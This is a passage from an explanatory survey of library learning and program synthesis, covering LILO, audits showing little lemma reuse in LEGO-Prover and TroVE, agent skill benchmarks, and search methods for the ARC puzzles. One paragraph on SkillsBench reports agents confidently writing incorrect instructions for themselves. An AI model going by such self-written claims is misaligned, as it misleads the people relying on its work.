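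| LILO without search or documentation | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| LILO without search | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| LILO | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

LILO clearly beat DreamCoder on strings and drawings. It also beat the language model alone in every domain, but much of that lead came from the added search. The evidence that the library itself helped is weak. Compared with a language model using the same search without library learning, LILO scored less than a point higher on strings and scenes and 11 points higher on drawings, where its three runs had a standard deviation of 22 points.

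The fourth and fifth rows show that documentation added 9.7 points on strings, 2.3 on scenes and nothing on drawings. But the language model did better with no library than with either the documented or the undocumented one. Unnamed functions made the model worse at the tasks, and naming them recovered only part of the loss. Grand and colleagues suspect that rewriting the example programs with functions like `fn_42` had in effect obfuscated them.

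The library helped more when the search had no language model. When the researchers froze each library and gave it to a plain enumerative search without the English descriptions, the search solved 64.3% of the string tasks with LILO's library, 41.6% with DreamCoder's and 22.0% with the starting language. This is consistent with the fact that a named vowel function saves an enumerator millions of attempts, whereas a language model can write out the five vowels itself.

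These scores are out of date. LILO's programs came from Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and newer models overtook it within a year. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024) describes a fine-tuned language model that solved 90% of its LOGO drawing test, more than LILO, from the picture alone and without learning a library. But the model almost never found a correct program on the first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of samples, with a check to discard the wrong ones, and it did worse on hand-drawn pictures.

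### Does a name make a function understood?

Some of AutoDoc's descriptions were wrong. In the drawing library, `fn_27` and `fn_34` both draw polygons, but their names refer to the loop of moves and turns they use, not to the shapes they draw. AutoDoc correctly described how an angle changes in `fn_27` but then applied the same idea to functions it didn't fit. Its description of `fn_31` leaves unclear which angle is meant, and it described a length in `fn_34` as doubling when the length stays constant. Grand and colleagues think errors like these may explain why documentation didn't help on the drawing tasks.

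Even a sensible function name can mislead readers about what the code does. LILO's library has a function called `replace_consonant_with_substring`, which looks for `not vowel_regex`. This finds the consonants in a lower-case English word, but read literally, it also treats the hyphen and digits in a string like "b-52" as consonants.

The documentation experiment measured whether a language model used the functions better, not whether people understood them. Language models rely on names in ways that have little to do with following the code. *When Names Disappear* (2025) replaced the names in programs and left everything else unchanged. The models' summaries then degenerated from stating a program's purpose to narrating it line by line. The models also got worse at predicting the programs' output, although the new names did not affect it.

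Misleading names cause more specific errors. *DOBF* (2021) presents a model trained to suggest names for anonymised code. The model correctly recognised a depth-first search, which follows one path through a network as far as it goes before trying another. Naming a single variable `queue`, which suggests a breadth-first search, made the model identify the code as that instead. AutoDoc supplies function names, and in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), changing the function name hurt summaries more than changing a parameter or variable name, although the function name appeared only 1.11 times per snippet on average.

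A generated name is best treated as a claim about the function. A false name may leave the reader worse off than `fn_34`, because someone who sees `fn_34` at least knows to read the code. LILO runs every program against its examples but has no comparable test for the descriptions, and Grand and colleagues leave verification to future work. Because the function is code, a reader can do some of this checking by hand, for instance by passing "b-52" to the consonant function.

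### Libraries that nobody reuses

Stitch extracts only code that already recurs. Other systems ask a language model to write functions that might be useful later. LEGO-Prover does this for mathematical proofs. Its prover turns informal proofs into formal ones for Isabelle, a program that checks them. Its evolver adds lemmas (small proven results) to a library and modifies old ones to make them more useful. The prover retrieves lemmas from this library. According to *LEGO-Prover* (2023), the library continuously improves the language model's ability to formalise proofs.

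Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked the published logs for lemma reuse. They searched the successful proofs for the exact text of every lemma in the prover's final prompts. A lemma that appeared in two proofs counted as reused once. Because the prover might change spacing or comments, they also ran a looser count that searched only for the lemma's name.

LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 appeared in the prompts for successful attempts. Only one lemma was reused verbatim and six were reused by name, each just once. The researchers then gave each problem its own database so that problems could not share anything. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. The sample is tiny, and a shared library can help little across so few problems, so the reuse counts are the stronger evidence.

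They also examined TroVE, which writes Python functions for problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question, of which five ignore the library, five create a new function and five import an existing one. It picks the answer by majority vote. When they reran TroVE on 3,201 questions, the final libraries held 15 learned functions. Correct solutions reused only two of these, `is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once. When they disabled imports but kept the 15 attempts, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

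Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that LEGO-Prover gained from retrying failed lemmas and TroVE from its majority vote. They call the original claims sensible, since both systems were designed to learn libraries and had been tested against reasonable alternatives. They also say the questions may be poorly suited to library learning, because MATH problems are diverse and Python's existing libraries already cover much of what they share.

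The LEGO-Prover paper had offered a possible answer, that many lemmas serve as reference examples even when the prover can't reuse them directly. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this "soft" reuse by measuring the share of a lemma's words that must be deleted or replaced before the lemma appears in the proof, ignoring any extra words in the proof. If eight words of a ten-word lemma appear in the proof in the right order, the score is 0.2. The paper then compared scores for lemmas that the prover had seen with scores for lemmas from the same library that it hadn't.

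Lemmas in the prompt resembled the resulting proof more closely than unseen lemmas did, so the prover did draw on them. But they were no more likely than unseen lemmas to resemble the proofs of two different problems. The prover was using each lemma for only one problem. There was no verbatim reuse in 273 new successful proofs.

LEGO-Prover still beat Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method with no library, in most of the tests that gave both methods the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, or 14 times with OpenAI's o3-mini model, largely because the evolver runs alongside the prover. The table shows how many problems each method solved before and after adjusting for cost.

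| Model and share of the test set | No library | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |

LEGO-Prover's advantage disappears when the simpler method gets the same budget. A library might need time to become useful, so the researchers also gave the simpler method more attempts, up to LEGO-Prover's full budget where they could afford it, and it still did as well or better. The results from smaller samples are noisy, but the full test with GPT-4o-mini is consistent with them.

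The same thing happened to TroVE. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the version without a library the same 15 attempts per question. That version solved 24% of the questions, twice the 12% in the original comparison, which had apparently allowed it far fewer attempts. TroVE solved 22%, and 25% after they fixed an error in how it counted votes. They attribute the original gain to extra computation and reject the 2024 audit's explanation. The two explanations overlap, however, because extra attempts improve answers through voting, which doesn't require a library.

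Berlot-Attwell and colleagues conclude that language models may be poor at refactoring when given only a prompt, and recommend leaving refactoring to a symbolic tool, as LILO does.

### Agents that store skills as code

Newer agents work with software tools and can save pieces of code, often called skills, for later use. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with MATH by building 126 tasks that each involve repeated work, such as analysing five code repositories in the same way. An agent could save a successful chain of tool calls as a function and call it again with new inputs.

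This time all eight models reused their saved skills, running each one between 3.2 and 4.8 times on average. Every model solved more tasks with skills than without. GPT-5.2 went from 109 to 114, and the open model GLM-4.7 went from 91 to 108. On tasks that a model solved both ways, it used between 11% and 79% fewer tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) with skills, so more computation can't explain the gains.

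But the comparison tests scripting as well as the reuse of saved skills. The agent without skills called tools one at a time and carried the results through the conversation, while the agent with skills could put the calls in a script that kept the results in variables. A throwaway script with a loop might have saved many of the same tokens. A second test is better evidence for the library. Gemini 3 Pro solved 16 of 21 hard tasks by itself and 19 when it started with skills from easier versions of the same tasks.

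The skills could not normally call each other. When Chen and colleagues allowed it, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, and its token use more than doubled. In one failure, a skill for looking up dog breeds returned an empty field for a rare breed, which crashed the skill that called it and the one above that. DreamCoder's layered functions worked on clean data, but with messy data each layer adds another place where an unexpected value can stop the program, and someone looking for the error has to trace it through all of them.

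Some evidence also favors storing skills as code rather than as written advice. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), a web-browsing agent that wrote and tested its own code skills beat the same kind of agent with text skills by 11.3% in success rate, and one with no skills by 23.5%. The paper attributes the gains mainly to testing, which is possible because the agent can run a program before adding it to the library.

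Agents do worse when they must write the skills before they have solved anything. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied skills in the form commercial coding agents use, a folder of written instructions that may also contain scripts. In three setups, skills written by people raised the share of tasks solved by 18 to 25 percentage points, while skills the agent wrote beforehand lowered it by 8 to 12 points. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes it confidently wrote incorrect instructions.

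*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a similar gap between human-curated and self-written skills in finance, though the self-written ones did no harm. Human-curated skills raised scores by 0.162 from a baseline of 0.366, while self-written skills raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.005. Curated skills helped most when they included tested code for the calculation. SkillCraft differs in that its agents saved procedures that had already worked.

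SkillsBench's figures warrant some caution because Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found two tasks where the gain depended on how the grader worked and four whose skill folders held only placeholders. Not all self-written skills fail. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports 53.4% on SkillsBench for an agent that tests and revises its own skills, against 59.7% with human-written ones.

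Once a skill works, it may no longer need the language model. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a language model wrote code for three robot tasks, such as moving a can and a pot, and the researchers then froze the code. With no model running, the code succeeded in 148 of 150 new arrangements of the objects. The can-and-pot skill cost $7.99 to produce, or less than a cent per use over a thousand uses. Because no model chooses the robot's actions at run time, a reader has only the program to inspect.

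## Program search without neural networks on the ARC puzzles

DreamCoder used a neural network to decide which programs to try first, and LILO used a language model. The ARC puzzles show how far program search gets without either. The program that won the first ARC contest in 2020 had no learned components, and AlexNot returned to that approach in 2026.

### The puzzles and the test sets

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019. The organisers of the later contests renamed it ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few demonstration pairs, which show an input grid and the matching output grid, and at least one test input. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the median number of demonstration pairs as three. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

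The solver has to work out the rule behind the example pairs and draw the output for the test input, with the right size and every cell correct. It gets two attempts. Every task has a different rule, so a solver can't prepare for any particular one. The tasks need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children usually have before age four. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task.

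In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can improve a system's skill with built-in knowledge or more training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, its amount of experience and how different the new tasks are. He therefore designed ARC to assume very little knowledge, offer very little experience and use a different rule for each puzzle.

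He expected program synthesis to suit such tasks. He sketched a solver that would use a DSL able to express ARC solutions, generate programs that fit the demonstration pairs, and rank them by simplicity or by a learned estimate of how likely they are. But he did not expect the simplest fitting program to generalise well merely because it is the simplest. So the preference for short programs, which settled the choice between `reverse(x)` and `reverse(sort(x))`, would not be enough on its own for ARC.

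ARC-AGI-2, a harder version in the same format, came out in 2025. It has several sets of tasks, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which set it comes from.

| ARC-AGI-2 set | Tasks | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 or about 1,000 (sources differ) | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | The organisers, though commercial AI services have received the tasks during testing |
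| Private evaluation | 120 | The organisers only |

Chollet and colleagues count 400 training tasks, while *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for newcomers, counts about 1,000. ARC Prize, the foundation that organises the contest, used the semi-private set for the standings during the 2025 competition and the private set for the final ranking. Anyone can look at the public evaluation tasks and write a function that happens to solve one of them, so the guide advises developers to use that set once, at the end.

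### One task as a program

Moffitt's *ARC-GEN* (2025) uses task 543a7ed5 from ARC-AGI-1 as its running example. Each input shows three pink rectangles on a cyan background, at least one of which has a hole. In the output, each rectangle has a green border one cell wide, and the holes are yellow. One demonstration pair has one hollow rectangle, the other has two, and the test input has three.

Michael Hodel's ARC-DSL is a library of about 160 Python functions for ARC grids. With its functions, a solution takes five lines:

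```
shapes = objects(grid, True, False, True)
frames = mapply(outbox, shapes)
framed = fill(grid, GREEN, frames)
holes  = mapply(delta, shapes)
output = fill(framed, YELLOW, holes)
```

`objects` finds the connected shapes. Its three switches restrict each shape to one colour, stop cells that touch only at a corner from counting as connected, and exclude the background. `outbox` returns the ring of cells just outside a shape. `delta` returns the cells within a shape's bounding rectangle that don't belong to the shape. `mapply` applies one of these functions to every shape and combines the results, and `fill` colours the cells.

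One rectangle in the test input is seven cells wide and three high, with a two-cell hole. For that rectangle, `outbox` returns 24 cells, which turn green, and `delta` returns two, which turn yellow. The program works for any number of hollow rectangles because it never counts them. Making the border red only requires replacing the word `GREEN`.

The program also depends on an assumption that a reader can find only by opening the function `objects`, which treats the most common colour in the grid as the background. If the pink rectangles covered more cells than the cyan, `objects` would ignore the pink and return the cyan areas as shapes.

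### What Hodel's library contains

The program is short because the library provides powerful functions. `objects` alone takes about thirty lines of Python and defines a concept of an object that every ARC solver is expected to have. Other functions find how far one shape must move to touch another, draw a ray from a cell in a given direction, or measure how often a pattern repeats. Hodel designed the functions for ARC and wrote a solution to each of the 400 training tasks to show that they were sufficient. Moffitt notes that in solutions written in such a language, specialised subroutines do most of the grid processing.

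Hodel's solutions range from a single call, for a task that only mirrors the grid, to dozens of lines. They can become hard to read well before they become long. One seven-line solution moves every shape up by its own height, and these two lines do the main work:

```
x4 = chain(toivec, invert, height)
x5 = fork(shift, identity, x4)
```

`chain` builds a function that measures a shape's height, makes the number negative and turns it into a vertical movement. `fork` builds a second function, which shifts a shape by whatever `x4` returns for that shape. Each part has a clear definition, so the program is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but few people would recognize these lines as "up by its own height". Functions that build other functions make the code compact but harder to read, and names like `x4` add to the difficulty.

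Functions that fit known tasks may not fit new ones. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver with its own DSL for objects. The solver completed 13.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks but only 3.5% of the evaluation tasks. The evaluation tasks are also harder, so the DSL may explain only part of the drop.

Even a program that solves every official example of a task can implement the wrong rule. Moffitt took solution programs from BARC, a project that covers about a quarter of the training tasks, and ran them on examples from a generator that varies features such as the number of boxes, their colours and the size of the grid. Only 3.7% succeeded. The rest may still be correct for the original puzzles, since a few examples can't settle whether a rule should cover green boxes as well as pink ones. But the failures show that programs can rely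 on many assumptions that go unnoticed.

At the extreme, a program can store the answers, like the lookup table in the list example. Moffitt worked on the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, where entrants wrote the shortest Python programs they could for the 400 training tasks. He expected some entrants to hard-code the output grids as large integers or compressed strings, so the organisers tested every entry on hundreds of generated examples per task, about 100,000 in all.

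Finding a program in Hodel's language is much harder than reading one. The five-line solution requires choosing seven functions, three switch settings and two colours. With 160 functions and ten colours, there are about 2 × 10^18 combinations. A search that never passes a colour where a function expects a shape can skip nearly all of these, but the number left still grows exponentially with program size.

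The result therefore depends on which programs the search tries first. *NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) uses a language model to write a few programs in Hodel's language, then uses their structure to order the search. The search solved 40% of the ARC tasks tested, while the model's own programs solved 13%. The systems in the rest of this section do not use a language model, so people have to guide the search in other ways.

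### The 2020 contest

Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, hosted the first ARC contest in 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind won it under the name "icecuber". He first wrote solutions to some of the public tasks by hand to see which operations would be useful. He then hand-coded 42 kinds of grid operation, or 142 functions counting variations. Some cut a grid into shapes, pick out the largest shape, or mirror and fill areas.

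Each function in Wind's search takes one input, either a grid or a list of grids, and has no other settings, so the search only has to choose which function to apply next. With Hodel's `fill`, a search also has to choose a grid, a colour and a set of cells. Wind's search tries chains of up to four functions, and there are 142^4, or about 407 million, chains of length four. Many chains produce the same grids (mirroring a grid twice returns the original), so the search stores each distinct result once and builds on it once.

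Many ARC outputs need more than one chain. Wind's program predicts the size of the output and then overlays the results of several chains. At each step it adds the result that best accounts for the cells it hasn't yet explained. In the rectangle task, one layer could supply the green borders and another the yellow holes. This method is greedy, so it never goes back to try a different first layer, even if that would have led to a better picture. It takes much less computation than testing every combination of layers.

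The program ranks its candidates first by how many demonstration pairs they reproduce and then by simplicity, which depends mostly on the length of the chains. The 2020 rules allowed three attempts per test input, so it submitted its three highest-ranked distinct answers.

Wind's program scored 20.6% on the private test set. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the same year, scored 0% on ARC when it had to produce the output grids directly. As Chollet had expected, searching for programs worked better in 2020 than direct prediction, even with no learning involved. But Wind wrote that he didn't feel his solution brought artificial general intelligence any closer. He had supplied the ideas himself, and the search learned nothing from one task that it could use on the next.

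The answers are fairly transparent. A chain of four operations with fixed meanings is short enough to follow by hand, and a reader can see from the ranking rule why the program ranked one candidate above another. An overlay of several chains is harder to interpret, because it may match the cells without corresponding to any rule that a person would state.

### Why ARC-AGI-2 left out brute-force tasks

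The organisers later found that 49% of the private tasks could be solved by at least one of the 2020 entries, which relied on brute-force program search. This was a problem for a test of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because a system that tries hundreds of millions of combinations to solve a puzzle hasn't learned efficiently, even if it finds the right rule. Case and Danger note in their account of his argument that brute force with unlimited resources could solve any task without intelligence.

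In a January 2025 passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. He thought that passing the test showed a system had some of this ability, but not how much. A score of 20%, or even 49%, doesn't show that a system has any of it, because brute-force search can reach those scores.

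For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. They also usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle, which makes it particularly hard to solve by enumeration. If each rule takes three of Wind's 142 functions, a machine that tests a million chains a second can try all 142^3 chains in about three seconds. Two such rules in succession take six functions, and the same machine would need about 95 days to try all 142^6 chains. A person who notices one of the rules can often set it aside and look for the other.

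People could still solve the new puzzles. The organisers tested each task on two to ten members of the public with no special training, and kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Wind's program, however, fell from 17% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set to 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's.

### AlexNot: compression, evolution and hand-written hunches

AlexNot, a compression-based system by Case and Danger, evaluates programs on their error and complexity together. Unlike Wind's program, it doesn't enumerate every short chain.

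The standard form of this idea is to ask how long a message would have to be to convey the demonstration outputs to someone who already has the inputs. The message could contain a program and a list of corrections for the cells that the program gets wrong:

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections

The rectangle task shows how the two parts trade off. The bit counts below come from a textbook calculation, not AlexNot's own formula. Naming one of 160 functions takes log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits, and naming one of ten colours takes 3.3 bits. Correcting one cell in a 15 × 15 grid requires specifying its position and colour, which takes about 11 bits.

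A program that draws the green borders but omits the yellow holes gets 24 cells wrong in the two demonstration pairs, so the corrections take 267 bits. The two missing lines of code require three function names and a colour, which take about 25 bits if we ignore the choice of which earlier result each function works on. Adding these lines shortens the message by more than 240 bits. If the program got only one cell wrong, correcting it would take 11 bits, fewer than the 25 bits of extra code, so the method would treat the cell as an exception.

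DreamCoder's all-or-nothing check treats a nearly correct program the same as a completely wrong one. Evolutionary search needs a graded score because it alters the better programs in a population. The program without yellow holes would probably score well enough to stay in the population, and a later change could then add the missing step.

Random changes would waste most of the effort, so AlexNot guides its changes with pattern-matchers, which are hand-written heuristics for the basic concepts that ARC puzzles rely on, such as movement, counting and whether things are the same or different. The pattern-matchers do a similar job to DreamCoder's network, but a person can read them. However, they cover only what AlexNot's developers thought of.

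AlexNot also returns a range of programs with approximate probabilities, which helps transparency. A single program that fits the demonstration pairs looks convincing even when its rule is wrong. If several plausible programs fit the pairs but produce different outputs for the test input, a reader can see that the examples don't determine the answer, and can compare the programs to see how they differ. The contest allows two attempts, so a solver can also submit the output of a second program.

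Case and Danger also applied a variant of the method, AlexNot-ODE, to sparse and noisy measurements over time instead of grids. They report that it rediscovered known differential equations from physics, the life sciences and business.

### How good are the scores?

Case and Danger report that AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, which corresponds to 16 of the 120 tasks. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, so the whole set would cost less than half a cent.

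AlexNot's developers describe its score as on a par with the top three of the 2025 contest, who scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. The score is just above third place and well below first. AlexNot was also tested on a public set of tasks, which its developers could see, while the contestants were scored on a private set. Even if the developers never looked, the public set has only 120 tasks, so the standard error on AlexNot's score is about three percentage points, which is too large for a fine comparison.

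They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and report a combined score of 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. This is not directly comparable with NVARC's official 24.03%, which ARC Prize (2025) lists as its score on the private set. NVIDIA, whose researchers built NVARC, announced 27.64% on the public leaderboard. Another version of NVIDIA's announcement gives 24.03% for the same leaderboard, but that is evidently the private-set score.

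If the 2026 leaderboard uses the same semi-private tasks as the 2025 one, AlexNot added about 3.9 points to NVARC's score, or four to five tasks out of 120. Using NVARC's private score as the baseline would have made the gain look like 7.5 points. A better test would run NVARC with and without AlexNot on the same hardware in the same week.

A gain of 3.9 points is smaller than the two separate scores might suggest. If AlexNot solved 13.33% of the semi-private tasks, NVARC solved 27.64%, and their successes were independent, at least one of them would solve 37.3%. The systems may tend to solve the same tasks, or AlexNot may do worse on tasks its developers haven't seen. The pair also has to share two attempts per test input, so a wrong answer from one system can displace a correct answer from the other. The result supports the claim that symbolic search can improve on a neural solver alone,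 but it is weak evidence about how much.

Small neural networks are the fairest comparison for AlexNot. Chollet and colleagues report 8% on ARC-AGI-2 for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters, and 4% for CompressARC, which has only 76,000. CompressARC's approach is particularly close to AlexNot's because both minimise description length, but CompressARC does so by adjusting network weights, and a person can't read the result as a rule. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports 7% on ARC-AGI-2 for a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports the best ARC-AGI-2 scores in this group, about 17% for a network with 75 million parameters and 22% for eight of them together.

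These scores come from different developers and may not all be from the same test set, but they suggest that readable program search is competitive with small networks that answer directly. AlexNot is also very cheap to run, whereas Cognizant's network took a little over four hours on a high-end graphics processor to train and produce its answers. AlexNot's price doesn't include the human work that went into its functions and pattern-matchers.

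Large models score much higher. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on the private set for its 2026 contest, the last on Kaggle to use ARC-AGI-2, but entrants must reach it within Kaggle's computing limits.

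## Language models that write programs for the ARC puzzles

Wind's search and Hodel's language both depend on a hand-written list of grid functions. A large language model does not need such a list because it can write ordinary Python, which can express any rule a computer can carry out. Nobody has to guess in advance which operations the puzzles will need. But Python also allows far more wrong programs than a small language does, so trying them all in order of length would be hopeless. Researchers therefore had a language model propose programs, then ran each one on the demonstration pairs to test it.

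### Sampling programs by the thousand

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 task and tested them on the demonstration pairs. ARC Prize gives his score as 43% on a leaderboard that uses 100 semi-private tasks. GPT-4o by itself reached only 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) lists his method at 42% on the 400 public evaluation tasks, with 8,160 attempts per task.

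Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per task, which is about 16 further doublings. It also objected that any brute-force search produces the same pattern, and that people don't solve the puzzles by generating thousands of candidates. The estimate assumes that the model and the way of using it stay the same, but both later changed.

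Jeremy Berman, an entrepreneur, scored higher than Greenblatt with fewer programs by revising the best ones. Berman writes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that Greenblatt's result prompted him to try. His system had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 write Python functions, scored them on the demonstration pairs, and put the best ones into new prompts that asked for improvements. It produced at most about 500 functions per task. ARC Prize reports that the system scored 53.6% on the 100 semi-private tasks in December 2024, compared with 14% for the same model without the search. Chollet and colleagues later called this kind of repeated proposing, checking and revising a refinement loop.

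### Writing the rule or predicting the grid

Greenblatt and Berman compared their systems with models that did no search, so their results don't separate the benefit of writing programs from the benefit of extra attempts. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They trained two copies of the same network, Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on the same problems. One copy learned to write a Python program for the task (induction), and the other learned to output the test grid directly (transduction).

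The researchers first wrote 100 programs by hand and later expanded the set to 160. Each came with an English description and a second program that generated suitable input grids. A language model mixed and altered the descriptions to make new ones, then wrote code for them. Running that code produced up to 400,000 new training puzzles with known solutions.

Induction has a major practical advantage because a program can be checked on the demonstration pairs before anyone relies on it. A predicted grid can't be checked this way, but the network always produces one. Li and colleagues therefore used a program if any candidate fitted the demonstrations, and the predicted grid otherwise. The table shows the share of tasks solved with two attempts.

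| Version | Test set | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First models | Public evaluation | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with better training problems | Public evaluation | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| Largest version | Public evaluation | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Reduced version for Kaggle | Private | 4% | 18% | 19% |

Neither writing programs nor predicting outputs directly was clearly better on the public tasks. In Li and colleagues' first experiments, each method failed on most of the tasks the other solved. They trained many models of each type from different random starting points, and models of the same type kept solving the same tasks, so the difference was not due to chance in training. On a separate set of puzzles, each built around a single concept, programs did better at counting, which is easy to code. Direct prediction did better at judgements such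 as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical, which are hard to code because a shape can look "more horizontal" in many ways.

The two methods overlapped more in the largest version. If the combined system solved every task that either method could solve, the overlap was 24% of all tasks, nearly two-thirds of those induction solved. The real overlap is probably a little smaller, because a wrong program that fits the demonstrations can replace a correct prediction. Even so, adding programs to the best direct predictor raised its score by almost 14 percentage points, to just under the 60.2% that another study measured for the average person.

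The last row of the table shows how much induction depends on computing power. The largest version sampled 20,000 programs per task, but the reduced version sampled fewer than 400 to fit Kaggle's limits. Induction fell to 4%, while transduction still scored 18%. Transduction predicts the answer directly and gives a usable one on its first pass, whereas induction may need to sample thousands of programs to find one that works.

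About 9% of the programs that fit the demonstrations still gave the wrong output for the test input. For about half of these, most of the other programs that fit the same demonstrations were right, so a majority vote would have corrected the error.

### SOAR: learning from failed programs

Sampling more programs from a fixed model eventually stops helping. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer built SOAR to improve the model using the programs it has written, including those that failed. For each task, the model first writes 3,000 Python programs. It then makes 3,000 revisions, each based on an earlier program and a record of which demonstrations that program got right or wrong. The search more often revises programs that reproduce more of the demonstrations, but sometimes tries others to avoid getting stuck.

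SOAR then turns the failures into training data. Suppose a task requires green borders and a program draws red ones. That program correctly solves a different task, one whose outputs have red borders. SOAR replaces the original outputs with the ones the program produced, then trains the model on the new task paired with the program. DreamCoder creates its "fantasies" in the same way from random programs. SOAR's failures are more relevant because they came from attempts at real puzzles.

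On tasks with known answers, SOAR also trains the model on successful revisions. Pourcel and colleagues found that training the model to revise programs made it better at writing them from scratch, and vice versa. They ran four rounds of search and training on the 400 training tasks, then two more on the public evaluation tasks, giving the system the demonstrations but not the test answers.

| Model | One program | 6,000 attempts, no training | SOAR |
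|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 1.0% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 1.0% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 1.5% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-Large-2, 123 billion | 2.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

These scores are on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. When the researchers pooled the programs from all five models, the score rose to 52%. ARC Prize's pages describe this figure in different ways. Chollet and colleagues write that SOAR improves performance "by up to 52%", while ARC Prize writes "up to 52%". The figure is the pooled score, not the gain from training, which was 19 to 23 percentage points for single models.

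Extra computation doesn't explain this gain, though it did explain the gains of TroVE and LEGO-Prover. Pourcel and colleagues gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model 12,600 attempts per task, to match the total computation of one round of SOAR, and it still did far worse. Training takes about 5% of the computation, much less than the search, which makes 6,000 attempts per task in every round.

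SOAR's method of choosing answers makes them harder to interpret. It groups programs by the test grid they produce, then adds up the votes for each grid, weighting each program's vote by the share of demonstrations it gets right. Programs that fail some demonstrations can therefore vote too. The winning grid may come from hundreds of programs with different rules, and possibly none of them gets every demonstration right. A person can still read any of these programs, but no single one explains why the system chose its answer.

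SOAR does favour short programs when it selects its training data, though only because long ones slow down the search.

### Pang's growing library

Eric Pang's 2025 solver stores what it learns as Python that a person can read, whereas SOAR stores it in the model's weights. Context7's *ARC-AGI Program Synthesis System*, an automatically generated summary of Pang's code, describes the solver as inspired by DreamCoder. The solver starts with an empty library and adds programs as it works through the tasks. Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, uses the library to write new programs.

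Kellogg (2025) lists Pang's system as scoring 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.56 per task and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $3.97 per task. Grok-4 alone scored 66.7% and 16.0%, so Pang's system added about ten points on each benchmark. It needed far fewer programs than Greenblatt's system.

This doesn't show how much of the gain came from the library. Pang's system also makes several attempts per task and runs each program on the demonstrations, and either could help without a library. To find out, someone would have to run the system without the library but with the same number of attempts, as researchers did for TroVE.

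### From Python to English

Berman's second system, also from 2025, kept the evolutionary search but had Grok-4 write instructions in plain English instead of code. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he explains that many ARC-AGI-2 rules were too complex to express elegantly in Python and led to "unwieldy, brittle code".

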